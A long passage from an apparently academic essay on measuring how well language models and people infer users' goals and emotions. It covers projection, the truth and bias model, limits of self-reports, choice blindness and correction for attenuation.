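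But Thornton's argument and the template study are about replies, and a reply can be good without containing an accurate guess. A conventional sentence of sympathy can comfort someone whose feelings the writer has misjudged. There is less evidence about guesses. In the study of social media posts, models agreed with each other about the authors' emotions more often than people agreed with each other, as one would expect if each model's guess resembled an average.

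The comparison between a model and a crowd is a hypothesis about how the model's guesses behave. The model produces one answer at a time without calculating an average of people's opinions, and its developers' later training may push that answer away from what most people would say.

An experiment like Oded and colleagues' could test the hypothesis if researchers averaged the students' ratings of each story and scored the result as if it came from one student. If the model beat most students but only matched the averaged ratings, averaging would be enough to explain its lead. If it beat the averaged ratings too, it would have to be using something in the transcripts that the students as a group had missed or misjudged.

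Averaging many perceivers' guesses about one person is different from guessing that the person is like the average user. If a hundred people watch the same man and each notices a faint sign of relief, their average guess may reflect it more reliably than any single guess. A model that resembles a crowd could therefore have some distinctive accuracy, but we could only tell how much by comparing its guesses with the typical user's report.

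### When typical knowledge is enough

Someone who asks how to get red wine out of a carpet almost certainly wants a clean carpet. A chatbot that assumes this is using real knowledge, and asking about the user's personality first would be tiresome. For many everyday requests, users' goals differ so little that there is hardly anything distinctive to know about the individual user.

iCog's *How stereotypes shape our perceptions of other minds*, an article on a cognitive science blog, describes a philosophical version of this defence. Fiebich and Coltheart propose that people sometimes predict what someone will do from associations between social groups, situations and behaviour. On this view, stereotypes can be an alternative to working out what is in the person's mind. The prediction may be correct either way, but the proposal also implies that correct predictions are weak evidence of mindreading.

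There is also a statistical reason to guess close to the average. Suppose the average user rates speed at 3, and one user's message hints at a rating of 1. If half the variance in such hints reflects real differences between users and half is noise, the guess with the smallest expected squared error is 2, halfway between them. Taking every hint at face value would make the guesses more sensitive to individual differences, but the errors would be larger on average.

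The best balance between knowing people in general and knowing a particular person should change as a perceiver learns more about that person. Lewis and colleagues cite a 2007 study of personality judgements by Biesanz, West and Millevoi, which found that the longer people had known someone, the less their accuracy came from knowing people in general and the more it came from knowing that person. A chatbot that remembers earlier conversations should show the same change. If its distinctive accuracy is no better after fifty conversations than after one, it has gained little from what the user told it, even if its typical-user accuracy is high.

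Zhu and colleagues found that longer comments did not lead to better guesses, which could be a sign of the same problem on a smaller scale. Even a perceiver that knows little about people can make typical guesses if it assumes that users want what it would want and its own preferences happen to be ordinary.

### Unusual users

A model that relies on knowledge of people in general is least accurate for the users who differ most from the average, and an overall score can hide this. Suppose the model's guesses have a correlation of 0.9 with the reports of 95 out of 100 users and −1 with those of the other five. The average is still about 0.8, even though the model has the order of those five users' priorities backwards.

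Researchers should therefore report scores for unusual users separately. One way is to measure how far each user's report is from the average report, divide the users into five equal groups by this distance, and give the score for each group. Even a very good perceiver will probably do worse with the most unusual group, because a sensible guess leans towards the average when the evidence is weak. It is therefore more useful to compare different perceivers on the same group. Two models with equal overall scores may differ greatly on the most unusual fifth of users.

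Some reports will look unusual only because the user ticked the wrong box or misunderstood the question. Asking the same users again later would help to distinguish these mistakes from goals that really are uncommon.

Researchers can also compare groups defined by age, gender or culture. Malik, Karnaze and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLMs Empathetic to All?*, tested how models' guesses change with what the models are told about a user's background. They took 300 first-person accounts of emotional events from a survey in which people had reported their own emotions, and hid words that gave the emotion away. They then paired every account with each of 315 invented descriptions of the user, called personas, and asked four models to name the emotion. The models, all now old, were LLaMA-3-70B, GPT-4o Mini, DeepSeek-V3 and Gemini 2.0 Flash.

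The models' answers matched the reported emotion only 12 to 18 percent of the time. The models could answer with any word, so some of the misses may have been near-synonyms. To measure the effect of the personas, Malik and colleagues converted each answer into intensity scores for eight basic emotions. The word "angry", for example, has an anger intensity of 0.824.

The guesses changed most often for personas who were under 18, gender-queer or from a Confucian culture. With LLaMA-3-70B, a Confucian background lowered the average anger intensity by 0.035 when it was the only detail given, and by 0.041 when the persona also included age and gender. These shifts are small on average, but Malik and colleagues report that they conflict with survey data on how much anger people in different cultures feel. The models also failed to reproduce the high levels of anger that the surveys found in African-Islamic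 countries.

The model received the same stories with every persona, regardless of who had written them. A changed guess therefore shows that the model predicts different feelings for different groups, but it can't show that the model is less accurate about real members of those groups. Researchers would need people in each group to report their own experiences to test that. The study of social media posts had such reports, and telling models the writers' real age group, gender and race improved their guesses only slightly.

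Information about a group can sometimes help people understand someone they would otherwise misread. The Perry Lab describes an experiment in which 99 students watched a video of an autistic adult telling a personal story. The students judged the speaker's feelings more accurately if the speaker had first disclosed the diagnosis. Because the experiment had only one speaker, it can't show whether the students had learned something about autistic people in general or had just paid closer attention. A test with many autistic speakers could distinguish the two by checking whether the students' guesses about one speaker also matched the other speakers' reports.

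## Projection of the perceiver's own view onto the user

Psychologists use the terms projection and assumed similarity for cases where a perceiver starts from their own preference, adjusts it too little, and reports the result as the other person's. For example, someone who loves very hot curries may be choosing a restaurant for a colleague who seems less adventurous. They book a place that serves milder curries, but the colleague wanted a sandwich.

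*Perspective Mistaking* (Eyal, Steffel and Epley, 2018) describes a person's own view as a fairly automatic starting point for judging someone else's. Moving away from it takes time, attention and motivation, so people who are rushed or distracted rely on it more. Researchers can distinguish projection from knowledge of people in general only when the perceiver's own preferences are unusual.

### What projection alone can score

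If a perceiver gives their own answers as guesses about the target's, the correlation between guesses and reports is the correlation between the two people's own answers. If that is 0.5, the perceiver scores 0.5 for "accuracy" without having read anything about the target. If the two people have opposite tastes, the score is negative.

Zoppolat, Overall and colleagues (2025), in *Accuracy and bias in the perceptions of partner's negative emotions*, had 138 couples in New Zealand discuss a serious problem in their relationship. Afterwards, both partners rated their own negative emotions, such as anger and hurt, and guessed their partner's. The guesses had a correlation of 0.60 with the partners' reports, which sounds impressive. But the two partners' reports of their own emotions had a correlation of 0.53, so people who had copied their own ratings would have done nearly as well. (They had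 just been through the same argument, so the similarity is no surprise.)

Projecting one's own views onto someone can be more accurate than trying to understand that person. Eyal and colleagues cite a 1987 experiment by Hoch in which married people would have predicted each other's preferences more accurately if they had assumed those preferences were the same as their own. This is because spouses tend to have similar views.

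Projection lowers accuracy when researchers pick topics on which two groups are known to disagree, as in many experiments on buyers and sellers or Republicans and Democrats. A Democrat who projects less onto Republicans on such a topic will be more accurate, even without learning anything about what Republicans think. Projection can therefore raise or lower test scores, depending on which people and questions the researchers choose.

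### Imagining another person's view and asking about it

A common remedy is to imagine yourself in the other person's position. When Eyal and colleagues described experiments of this kind to 336 people, about two thirds predicted that it would improve accuracy. It did not improve accuracy in the 25 experiments the researchers ran, and its overall effect was a small loss of about a quarter of a standard deviation.

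The last experiment compared imagining a partner's perspective with asking the partner directly, using 104 couples who had been together for ten years on average. One partner predicted, on a seven-point scale, how strongly the other would agree with 20 statements, such as one about wanting to spend a year in London or Paris. Some predictors could use any strategy. Others first spent five minutes writing about a day in their partner's life as if they were the partner. The rest spent five minutes asking their partner about all or half of the statements. The partners answered aloud without using the scale, so the predictors still had to turn what they heard into a number.

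| Strategy | Correlation with partner's answers | Average gap in points | Exactly right, out of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any strategy | 0.50 | 1.46 | 4.90 |
| Imagining the partner's day | 0.39 | 1.71 | 3.95 |
| Asking about the even-numbered statements | 0.65 | 1.15 | 7.43 |
| Asking about the odd-numbered statements | 0.66 | 1.21 | 6.35 |
| Asking about all the statements | 0.81 | 0.88 | 8.60 |

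Imagining made people significantly less accurate on only one of the three measures, the average gap, and each group had only about 20 couples. The benefit of asking is much clearer. People who asked about half of the statements improved only on that half, because the statements were chosen so that an answer to one gave no clue about the others. The predictors seemed unaware of how much asking had helped, since average confidence was around 7 out of 10 in every group and did not differ significantly between them.

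Eyal and colleagues argue that imagining being someone else gives people no new information. People may rely less on their own view, but what they use instead is no more accurate. In an earlier experiment with the same kind of statements, people told to imagine being their partner projected less: the correlation between their own answers and their guesses was 0.37, compared with 0.57 for people who got no instructions. Yet the two groups' guesses were about equally accurate, with correlations of 0.46 and 0.48. The group told to imagine being their partner got more answers exactly right, but this advantage disappeared when the researchers repeated the experiment.

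In seven of the experiments, some people received the opposite instruction, to base their guesses on their own answers. They projected considerably more than the control group but were not significantly less accurate. How much someone projects is therefore separate from how well they understand the other person, and a single accuracy score can't distinguish the two.

### The truth and bias model

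West and Kenny's truth and bias model, published in 2011, estimates the two quantities separately. Riehm (2026), in *The Interpersonal ELIZA Effect*, calls the separation of accuracy from bias the standard way to study perception in close relationships. For projection, the equation is

J − T̄ = d + t(T − T̄) + b(B − T̄) + e

Here J is the perceiver's guess (the judgement), T is the target's own report (the "truth"), and B is the perceiver's own answer to the same question. T̄ is the average of the targets' reports, and e is the leftover error. Three numbers have to be estimated:

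- The truth force, t, is how far the guess moves when the target's report rises by one point and the perceiver's own answer stays the same.
- The bias force, b, is how far the guess moves when the perceiver's own answer rises by one point and the target's report stays the same.
- The directional bias, d, is how much too high or too low the guesses are when the target's report and the perceiver's own answer are both average.

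"Truth" is West and Kenny's word, but in this paradigm T is still only a self-report.

Subtracting T̄ from all three variables, which is called centring, makes d interpretable. Without it, d would describe a guess about someone whose report was zero, a value that may not be on the scale. The best number to subtract depends on the study. *Half Empty and Half Full?*, in which couples rated each other's loving behaviour every day, subtracted each partner's own average across the days, so the truth force measured whether people noticed their partner's better and worse days.

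Suppose Mia is planning a holiday with Tom and guesses, on a scale from 0 to 10, how much he cares about each of five things.

| | Tom's report (T) | Mia's own answer (B) | Mia's guess (J) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low cost | 9 | 9 | 10 |
| Beaches | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| Museums | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| Hiking | 7 | 3 | 5 |
| Quiet | 3 | 7 | 7 |

Tom's average is 5. Subtracting 5 from every number and fitting the equation gives

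J − 5 = 1 + 0.25(T − 5) + 0.75(B − 5)

The truth force is 0.25, the bias force is 0.75 and the directional bias is 1. It is as if Mia started from her own rating, moved a quarter of the way towards Tom's and then added a point. For hiking, she would start at 3, move to 4 and guess 5. (The equation fits perfectly only because the data are invented. Real guesses are scattered, and estimating the three numbers well takes far more than five of them.)

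Mia's guesses correlate at 0.69 with Tom's report, although they depend three times as much on her own preferences as on his. If she had just copied her own answers, the correlation would have been 0.50, the same as between her preferences and his. But copying would have had a smaller average error, 1.6 points instead of 1.8, so whether her small adjustments helped depends on the scoring rule.

Now suppose Mia guesses the priorities of two other friends with the same truth force and bias force, and that their ratings are as spread out as hers. If a friend's priorities are unrelated to Mia's, her correlation drops to 0.32. If they have a correlation of −0.5 with hers, it drops to −0.19. She is equally sensitive to all three friends' priorities, but her score ranges from good to worse than chance.

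### What the model finds in couples

Zoppolat and colleagues also studied 121 couples in the Netherlands, who talked for seven minutes about a conflict of interest, such as whose family to visit for the holidays. Each partner then watched the recording and rated their own and their partner's anger in each 30-second segment.

In Steinebach, Stein and Schnell's *Messenger-based assessment of empathic accuracy in couples' smartphone communication* (2025), couples judged each other from text messages, which is closer to what a chatbot does. For ten days, 51 couples used a messaging app that prompted both partners to rate their own and each other's current mood for valence (how pleasant it was) and arousal (how activated the person felt). Neither partner could see the other's ratings.

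The first two columns of numbers are ordinary correlations. The last two come from the truth and bias model.

| What people judged | Similarity of partners' own reports | Guesses and reports | Truth force | Bias force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anger during the talk | 0.24 | 0.30 | 0.08 | 0.35 |
| Negative emotions after the talk | 0.53 | 0.60 | 0.31 | 0.59 |
| Valence while texting | 0.28 | 0.37 | 0.26 | 0.42 |
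| Arousal while texting | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.09 | 0.29 |

The bias force is larger than the truth force in every row. The guesses were also little better than pure projection would have been, and for arousal they were no better. People picked up something about their partners, since all four truth forces are statistically significant, but an ordinary correlation overstates how much.

Some of the low truth forces may be due more to the studies' limitations than to people's inaccuracy. The Dutch couples' average anger was only 1.69 on a scale from 1 to 7, so there were few changes to notice. In about a quarter of the texting couples' joint ratings, the partners responded more than 15 minutes apart, so the guess and the report may have been about different moods. Steinebach and colleagues had also planned for 200 couples.

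Gere and LaBuda (2023), in *A Meta-Analytic Review of Accuracy and Bias in Romantic Partner Perceptions*, report that people projected more when judging their partner day by day, while their overall judgements tracked their partner's reports better. A test on passing moods may therefore find more projection than a test on lasting preferences, even with the same perceivers.

Directional bias can be large in people who are otherwise sensitive to their partners. Among the Dutch couples, men who described themselves as inattentive to their partner tracked changes in her anger (a truth force of 0.17) but overestimated it by about a quarter of a point. Men who described themselves as attentive neither tracked these changes nor overestimated her anger. Zoppolat and colleagues think the inattentive men may have been overly alert to signs of anger.

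### When a bias force is not projection

A bias force shows that the guesses are associated with the perceiver's own answers after controlling for the target's reports. Projection is only one possible explanation.

The target's report may be inaccurate. Suppose Tom cares a lot about low cost but rates it 5 because he doesn't want to seem stingy. Mia, who also cares about cost, correctly guesses 9. Her guess is far from Tom's report and matches her own answer, so it raises the model's estimate of projection. Errors in self-reports therefore tend to make perceivers who resemble the target look less accurate and more biased than they are.

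The guess can also influence the perceiver's own view. Someone who believes that their partner is angry may become angry too, so that the guess affects how they rate their own anger.

Conversation can also change people's own answers. In Eyal and colleagues' last experiment, the people who asked about every statement were the most accurate, but their guesses also agreed most with their own answers, with a correlation of 0.53 compared with 0.35 for people free to use any strategy. Their opinions also ended up closer to their partner's (0.44 compared with 0.31). Eyal and colleagues warn that the 0.53 correlation may reflect partners influencing each other instead of projection. A chatbot could influence its user in the same way. For example, someone who has just read its budget itinerary may report that saving money was the goal.

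### What a language model could project

A person planning someone else's dinner can consult their own appetite, but a language model has no appetite and no memories of a marriage or holidays, so it isn't obvious what it could project onto a user. ELIZA, a 1966 chatbot that turned users' words into questions, clearly had nothing to project. Riehm points out that it stored only transformed copies of what users typed and attributed nothing to them.

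In modern models, one candidate for the perceiver's own answer is the model's default response to the same task. For example, a model asked for a week of dinners with no further details might usually produce healthy meals. If it then assumes that a user who asks for dinners wants to eat healthily, its guess could come from its default response instead of the user's message.

Training could also instil preferences about what a good answer looks like. Developers commonly reward models for responses that people rate highly, which may favour thoroughness. A model might then overestimate how much a particular user values thoroughness. This could explain why Gemini, in ThoughtTrace, assumed that a user approved of the unrequested extras in a workout plan, but it may instead have misinterpreted the user's next message.

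A third possibility is that the model has an idealised picture of how people think. It may treat each message as a step in a sensible plan, because explanations of human behaviour in its training data tend to give reasons that make sense. But users also get bored, change their minds or send a message just to finish a task, as in the note "trying to conclude". This would be projection in a looser sense, since the model would be applying a standard of good reasoning rather than its own preference.

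The studies of models described so far offer only suggestive evidence of projection. In Li and colleagues' study, the models may have agreed closely with one another because they share similar defaults, or because each had learned what people in general feel. In Malik and colleagues' study, the personas had a small effect, which could mean that the models adjusted too little, as a person might, but a small adjustment is correct if the background makes little difference.

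In Zhu and colleagues' study, having the models first imagine the user's situation didn't help overall, a result that roughly parallels Eyal's experiments. Like the people who imagined their partner's day, the models got no new information this way, whereas a chatbot does get some by asking the user a question.

Projection would be especially hard to notice in tests with simulated users, where a language model plays the user and supplies the "self-report". If the same model also does the guessing, it may have nearly the same preferences as the simulated user, so it could score almost perfectly by giving its own answers. Two models trained on similar data could have the same problem to a lesser degree. Only a comparison with real users' reports can show how much of the score would remain with real users.

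### A test for projection in a model

To apply the truth and bias model, a researcher first needs the language model's own answer. They could describe a task without any details about a user and ask the language model how much it would care about each of several goals. They should ask many times, in fresh conversations and with different wordings, because a single answer may depend on the phrasing. If the language model replies that it has no preferences, the researcher can have it do the task instead and rate the results. For example, a hundred dinner plans would show whether it tends to favour health, speed or low cost.

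Real users then report their own goals, preferably before they see any reply, and the model guesses those goals from their messages. The researcher enters the users' reports as T and the model's default answers as B. The average user's rating of each goal should go in as a third variable, M:

J − T̄ = d + t(T − T̄) + b(B − T̄) + c(M − T̄) + e

Without M, a model that correctly predicted what most people want would appear to be projecting whenever its default was close to the average. The test needs many goals because the model has only one default answer for each. Some of those defaults must differ clearly from the average user's rating, because no analysis can separate the two if they are always the same.

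Directional bias also needs more care here than in the studies of couples. When both partners act as perceiver and target, their own answers and the targets' reports have the same average. A model's defaults may have a different average from users' reports. Suppose the defaults average 7 and the reports average 5. With a bias force of 0.5 and c at zero, the guesses will be a point too high on average even if d is zero. The average error alone would not show that it came from the model's defaults.

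A simpler check is to compare users who resemble the model's default with users who don't. The two groups should be equally unusual, since any perceiver tends to do worse with unusual people. Suppose the average user rates speed at 5, the model's default is 8, and two users report 8 and 2, each three points from the average. A model that starts from the average and moves halfway towards each user's real rating will guess 6.5 and 3.5, an error of 1.5 for both. If it starts from its default instead, it will guess 8 and 5, which is exactly right for the first user and three points off for the second.

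The researcher can give several models the same test. If each model's errors lean towards its own default more than towards the other models' defaults, general knowledge of people is a less likely explanation, because the models presumably share much of it. The researcher can also ask each model what share of users would choose each option. People tend to overestimate how many others share their opinions (the false consensus effect). A model shows the same pattern if it overestimates the share of users who would make the same choice as it would.

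Even a clear result would not establish how the model reached its guess. A person who likes hot curry has that preference before anyone asks them to choose a restaurant for a colleague, but a model may have no preference until a prompt asks for one. Its answer about what it would want for dinner may be an estimate of what people usually want. If that estimate is wrong, the model's default answer and its guess about the user would agree because they share the same error, even though neither was based on the other.

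An experiment could test the cause more directly by changing the model's own default answers. Researchers could train copies of one model to favour either speed or low cost when answering for themselves, without training them on guesses about anyone else, and then give all the copies the same users' messages. If the copy trained to favour speed started to guess that users were in a hurry, the change in its own answers would have spread to its guesses about other people. An instruction such as "you prefer quick meals" would take less work than training, but the results would be harder to interpret because the model might treat the instruction as information about the user.

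## What users do not know about their own goals

All the tests described so far treat the user's report as the right answer, but users can be wrong about their own goals. Suppose someone asks a chatbot for help with job applications and reports that they want a higher salary, when their real reason is to get away from a manager who checks their work every hour. A model that guesses the real reason would score lower than one that guesses "a higher salary".

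### Reasons people give for their choices

In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) argued that people have little or no direct access to the mental processes behind their choices and judgements. In one experiment, presented as a consumer survey, interviewers asked 52 passers-by to examine four pairs of nylon stockings laid out in a row and say which was the best quality. The pairs were identical, but people chose the one on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. When the interviewers asked why, nobody mentioned the stockings' position. When they asked directly whether position could have made a difference, almost everyone said no.

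Nisbett and Wilson propose that people who are asked for a reason look for a plausible one instead of remembering the real one. A fine knit, for example, sounds like a better reason to prefer a pair of stockings than its position on the right. They concede that some people may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking foolish. Still, the pairs were identical, so nobody can have chosen one because it was better made.

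If people explain themselves by looking for plausible reasons, an outsider should be able to give the same explanations. Nisbett and Bellows tested this by having women read the file of an applicant for a crisis counsellor job. The experimenters varied five details, including whether the file described the applicant as attractive and whether she had spilled coffee on the interviewer's desk. Readers rated her on four qualities and said how much each detail had influenced each rating. The experimenters calculated the actual influence by comparing readers who had seen a detail with readers who hadn't. Observers who never saw the file estimated how each kind of detail would affect their own judgement.

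| Quality | Correlation of readers' reports with observers' estimates | Correlation of readers' reports with actual influence |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | 0.99 | 0.94 |
| Likeability | 0.89 | −0.31 |
| Sympathy for clients | 0.84 | 0.14 |
| Flexibility | 0.77 | 0.11 |

Readers were right about what had influenced their ratings of intelligence, but observers were just as accurate (0.98). Nisbett and Wilson think this is because everyone learns what should count as a sign of intelligence. For the other three qualities, an empathic accuracy test would have given the observers excellent scores for matching the readers' reports, even though those reports bore almost no relation to what had influenced the ratings.

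Each correlation is based on only five details, so the figures are rough. Critics have also disputed the statistics and argued that a reanalysis shows the readers had some access to their own reasoning.

### Choices that people never made

Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, used a card trick to test whether people notice when someone swaps the option they chose for the one they rejected. They showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. After some of the choices, the experimenter handed participants the photograph they had chosen and asked why they had chosen it, but for three of the pairs secretly handed them the other photograph instead.

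People noticed the swap immediately in only 46 of 354 cases, or 13 percent. Including every later sign of detection, the figure was at most 26 percent. People were no more likely to notice when the two faces looked very different.

People who didn't notice the swap explained a choice they hadn't made in as much detail, and with as much emotion and confidence, as their real choices. Someone who had picked a blonde woman might say they had chosen the woman in the swapped photograph for her dark hair. But some people gave reasons that fitted only their original choice, such as praising a woman's smile while holding a photograph of a solemn woman. Johansson told the British Psychological Society that later interviews had ruled out the possibility that people noticed the swaps but were afraid to mention them.

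The researchers called the effect choice blindness. *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) tested for it with chatbot replies. The study imitated reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which developers train models on people's judgements of which reply is better. Fifty people each compared 20 pairs of replies. For four of the pairs, Wu showed them the rejected reply on the next page, told them they had selected it and asked them to justify the choice.

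People objected to only 9 percent of the 200 swaps. One person had preferred an answer that connected Lucifer's name "morning star" with the planet Venus. When the page swapped in the other answer, which called Lucifer himself a planet, they praised it as specific and accurate.

The 9 percent figure probably understates how much people noticed. It counts only cases where language models judged that someone had explicitly written that this was not the reply they had chosen. Overall, 40 percent of participants showed some awareness of the swaps. Nine people who had never objected described the trick in a questionnaire at the end.

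Choice blindness threatens reports like "I wanted a friendlier answer" more than reports like "I need to be in Rome on Friday". Someone who had asked for a flight to Rome would surely notice a ticket to Oslo. Participants in both experiments had little reason to care about their choices, and Wu notes that people detect a third to a half of swaps when researchers reverse their answers to moral and political questions. *Measuring Human Preferences in RLHF is a Social Science Problem* (2026) argues that researchers should check whether raters have stable preferences before trying to model each rater's.

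An unnoticed swap may also change what people want. In *Choice Blindness and Preference Change*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2013) tested whether people who had accepted a swapped face would later prefer it. According to Wu, the effect carried over to later choices. If goals work the same way, a user who explains a goal they never had may come to adopt it.

### Reporting a thought and explaining it

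Ericsson and Simon (1980), in *Verbal Reports as Data*, replied that results like Nisbett and Wilson's do not discredit self-reports in general. On their account, people can report what they are paying attention to, because it is in short-term memory. When asked about something they never paid attention to, they have no memory of it to consult, so they have to infer an answer. The passers-by had probably never thought about the position of the stockings, so they could only guess whether it had influenced them.

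When people report their thoughts while they work, their reports fit their behaviour much better. Ericsson and Simon cite an analysis of an experiment in which people sorted cards and stated the rule they were using. On all but 11 of 34,408 trials, they put the card where they had said they would. (This is an easy case, because the rules were simple and people had only just stated them.)

Ericsson and Simon also explain why many of the studies reviewed by Nisbett and Wilson produced poor reports. Some researchers waited too long before asking. Some gave so much background in the question that people could answer without trying to remember. Others asked for information that could not have been in anyone's memory, such as how people would have reacted in different circumstances. A researcher who wants to know a chatbot user's goal should therefore ask about a particular message soon after the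 user sends it, rather than ask later why the user generally uses chatbots for cooking.

Ickes's procedure largely follows this advice, since targets report only thoughts they distinctly remember. ThoughtTrace asked users why they had sent each message, which could mean either the purpose or the cause. Users can usually report a purpose, such as "I wanted to know which documents to bring", and even Nisbett and Wilson accept that people know more than observers do about their own plans. But a user who gives a cause, such as "I asked because I'm a perfectionist", may have inferred it just as an observer would. Asking "What were you trying to find out?" would avoid the ambiguity.

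### What friends judge better

*Who Knows What About a Person?* (Vazire, 2010) compared people's ratings of their own personalities with ratings by friends and strangers. According to Washington University in St. Louis' *Others may know us better than we know ourselves, study finds* (2010), the 165 participants took an IQ test, joined a leaderless group discussion, and gave a speech about their own bodies in front of stern experimenters. These tasks measured participants' intelligence, dominance and anxiety without relying on anyone's opinion.

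People judged their own anxiety more accurately than their friends did, but friends were better judges of their intelligence and creativity. Strangers, friends and the people themselves judged extraversion about equally well. Vazire argues that anxiety is hard for others to see, and that people care too much about their own intelligence to judge it impartially.

Vazire writes in an article for the Association for Psychological Science that some people overestimated themselves on such traits and others underestimated themselves, so self-ratings had "almost no relationship to reality". Beer and Vazire (2017) later tested the theory in *Evaluating the predictive validity of personality trait judgments* by tracking 87 people's behaviour with audio recordings over two days, and found modest effects.

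Only the user can observe a passing wish directly, which should make them the best judge of it, but goals can also matter to people's self-image. A student who asks for help with an essay on a poem may prefer to think that they want to understand the poem, when they mainly want to hand something in by midnight. Vazire's reasoning implies that a model is most likely to know more than the user when a goal is embarrassing or flattering and shows in the user's behavior. This is an extrapolation, because Vazire studied lasting traits, and no test comparable to an IQ test measures what someone wants from a conversation.

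### When saying it helps to make it true

People usually treat each person as the authority on what that person wants. Philosophers call this first-person authority and disagree about where it comes from. One explanation is that people have more evidence about themselves than anyone else does, so they are usually right but can be wrong.

Another view is that a person's sincere statement of what they want, called an avowal, partly determines their goal. Suppose a friend asks someone who hasn't thought about their holiday whether they want to go to the beach or a city. They think about both, make a decision rather than look for a preference they already had, and answer "the beach". The beach is now their goal because they have committed themselves to it, and a friend who insisted that they really wanted the city would be misunderstanding what they had just done.

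Vazire rejects the idea that people are by definition experts on themselves, because "personality is not the story — it's the reality". This objection is convincing for intelligence, since nobody becomes intelligent by claiming to be, but it has less force against what people say about their own goals, because people can adopt a goal by deciding on it.

Declaring a goal may determine what a user wants from now on, but not what they wanted ten minutes earlier or what caused them to want it. Their behaviour also matters, because someone who says they want to save money and then rejects every cheap option has not made saving their goal.

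If the avowal view is right, and people sometimes form a goal by stating it, a correct report can still be a poor test of a model. A user who decides to go to the beach only when the researcher asks has given the model no earlier evidence of that goal. The view also makes choice blindness harder to interpret. Someone who defends a chatbot reply they rejected, believing they chose it, is wrong about their earlier choice but may prefer that reply by the time they finish defending it.

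### Tasks and the aims behind them

Users probably know their goals better at some levels than at others. Zhu and colleagues asked users about their tasks, the steps in using a product, and the kind of person or life they wanted. Someone who packs a portable charger is probably thinking about keeping their phone charged. They may never have connected the charger with a need for security until the researchers gave them a brochure about psychological needs. On Ericsson and Simon's account, the user would then have to infer the connection, and the brochure would supply plausible answers.

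In the charger example, all three guesses scored lower on life aims than on tasks. Poor self-knowledge could explain this, but the guesses also scored lower on the steps in using the charger, which its owner should know well. Differences in wording or in how hard the guesses were are therefore at least as likely to be the cause. Researchers could test this by asking the same users about the same products again. If their reports of tasks stayed the same and their reports of life aims changed, even an excellent guesser would score lower on life aims.

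### Random errors and the consistency ceiling

A random error is one that a perceiver could not have predicted. A user who hesitates between 3 and 4 on a rating scale may tick either, depending on the moment. Such errors lower the correlation between guesses and reports, according to a standard formula:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of guesses × reliability of reports)

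The true correlation is what the researcher would find if neither the guesses nor the reports contained random error. Researchers often estimate the reliability of a report by asking people the same question twice and correlating the answers. If the true correlation is 0.6, the guesses have a reliability of 0.9 and the reports have a reliability of 0.7, the observed correlation is 0.6 × √(0.9 × 0.7), or about 0.48. Even if the true correlation and the reliability of the guesses were both 1, the observed correlation would be only √0.7, or about 0.84.

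Dividing the observed correlation by the square root of the reliability of users' reports gives an estimate of the true correlation. Psychologists call this the correction for attenuation. The correction will be too large if users changed their goals between the two occasions, because their reports will look less reliable than they were, and too small if users remembered their first answer and repeated it.

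In *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) compared how accurately a language model predicted people's survey answers with how consistently people repeated those answers. An AI interviewer talked to 1,052 American adults for about two hours each, and they also filled in surveys. The model used each person's interview and survey answers to predict how that person had answered other questions from the General Social Survey, which is widely used in the social sciences. When people answered the questions again two weeks later, they gave the same answer 79.5 percent of the time. In a 2026 revision of the study, Claude Opus 5.5 matched their first answers 72.8 percent of the time.

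The 72.8 figure is about 92 percent of people's own consistency (79.5). *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (2026) cites 86 percent for the 2024 study. The newer result is higher, but the model may not be the only thing that changed.

These percentages are less impressive than they sound, because always guessing the most common answer in the sample would have given the right answer 59.3 percent of the time. That is already 75 percent of people's consistency, which was 79.5 percent. The model covered about two thirds of the distance between 59.3 and 79.5 percent.

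Park and colleagues also corrected some of their correlations for attenuation. On questions with ordered answers, this raised the correlation between the model's predictions and people's answers from 0.64 to 0.74. People's own answers, given two weeks apart, correlated at 0.76, and dividing 0.64 by √0.76 gives 0.73. Nearly all of the correction was therefore for people's inconsistency rather than the model's.

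Other researchers now use similar benchmarks for digital twins, simulations of particular people. *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* describes twins built from Twin-2K-500, a dataset with more than 500 answers per person. The twins averaged 71.7 percent accuracy, about 88 percent of the human retest benchmark, but reproduced only about half of the behavioural effects tested. *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins* (2026) corrects for attenuation in the correlations between twins' and people's personality scores, and treats people's own answers as the gold standard.

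A model can exceed people's consistency, even though that consistency is often called a ceiling. If reports have a reliability of 0.7, a user's second report has a correlation of 0.7 with the first, while a perfect model's guesses would have a correlation of 0.84 with it. The second report does worse because it contains random errors of its own. A score above 100 percent of people's consistency is therefore not necessarily a sign of cheating.

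Users can also be consistently wrong about their goals. Someone who always says they exercise for their health, but really does it for their looks, gives perfectly reliable reports, and correcting for attenuation will not reveal the mistake.

Park and colleagues' study may include an example of this problem. People also played economic games in which they could win real money, and their choices were stable over two weeks (a correlation of 0.90). Yet interviews and surveys didn't help the model predict these choices. On a scale from 0 to 1, its average error was 0.29 with them and 0.27 with only demographic information. Park and colleagues suggest that interviews may capture how people understand themselves without capturing how they act when something is at stake. However, the model also tended to make more profitable choices than people did, so the errors may come from the model rather than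 from gaps in people's self-knowledge.

### A score that ranks two models wrongly

A model can learn to reproduce users' errors about their own goals if those errors follow a pattern. Suppose 100 students ask a chatbot for help with an essay. Each wants either to understand the subject or just to get the essay done, and 70 of them report their goal correctly.

Model A is right about 80 of the students, and its mistakes are unrelated to theirs. It therefore matches 56 of the 70 correct reports (80 percent) and 6 of the 30 wrong ones (20 percent). Model B has learned what students tend to say and matches 90 percent of the reports, whether or not they are correct.

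| Students | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Report right, guess right | 56 | 63 |
| Report right, guess wrong | 14 | 7 |
| Report wrong, guess right | 24 | 3 |
| Report wrong, guess wrong | 6 | 27 |
| **Guess matches report** | **62** | **90** |
| **Guess is right** | **80** | **66** |

Model B scores 28 points higher than model A on the test, although it is right about 14 fewer students. Its lead comes from repeating 27 of the students' 30 mistakes, while model A loses points for 24 correct guesses.

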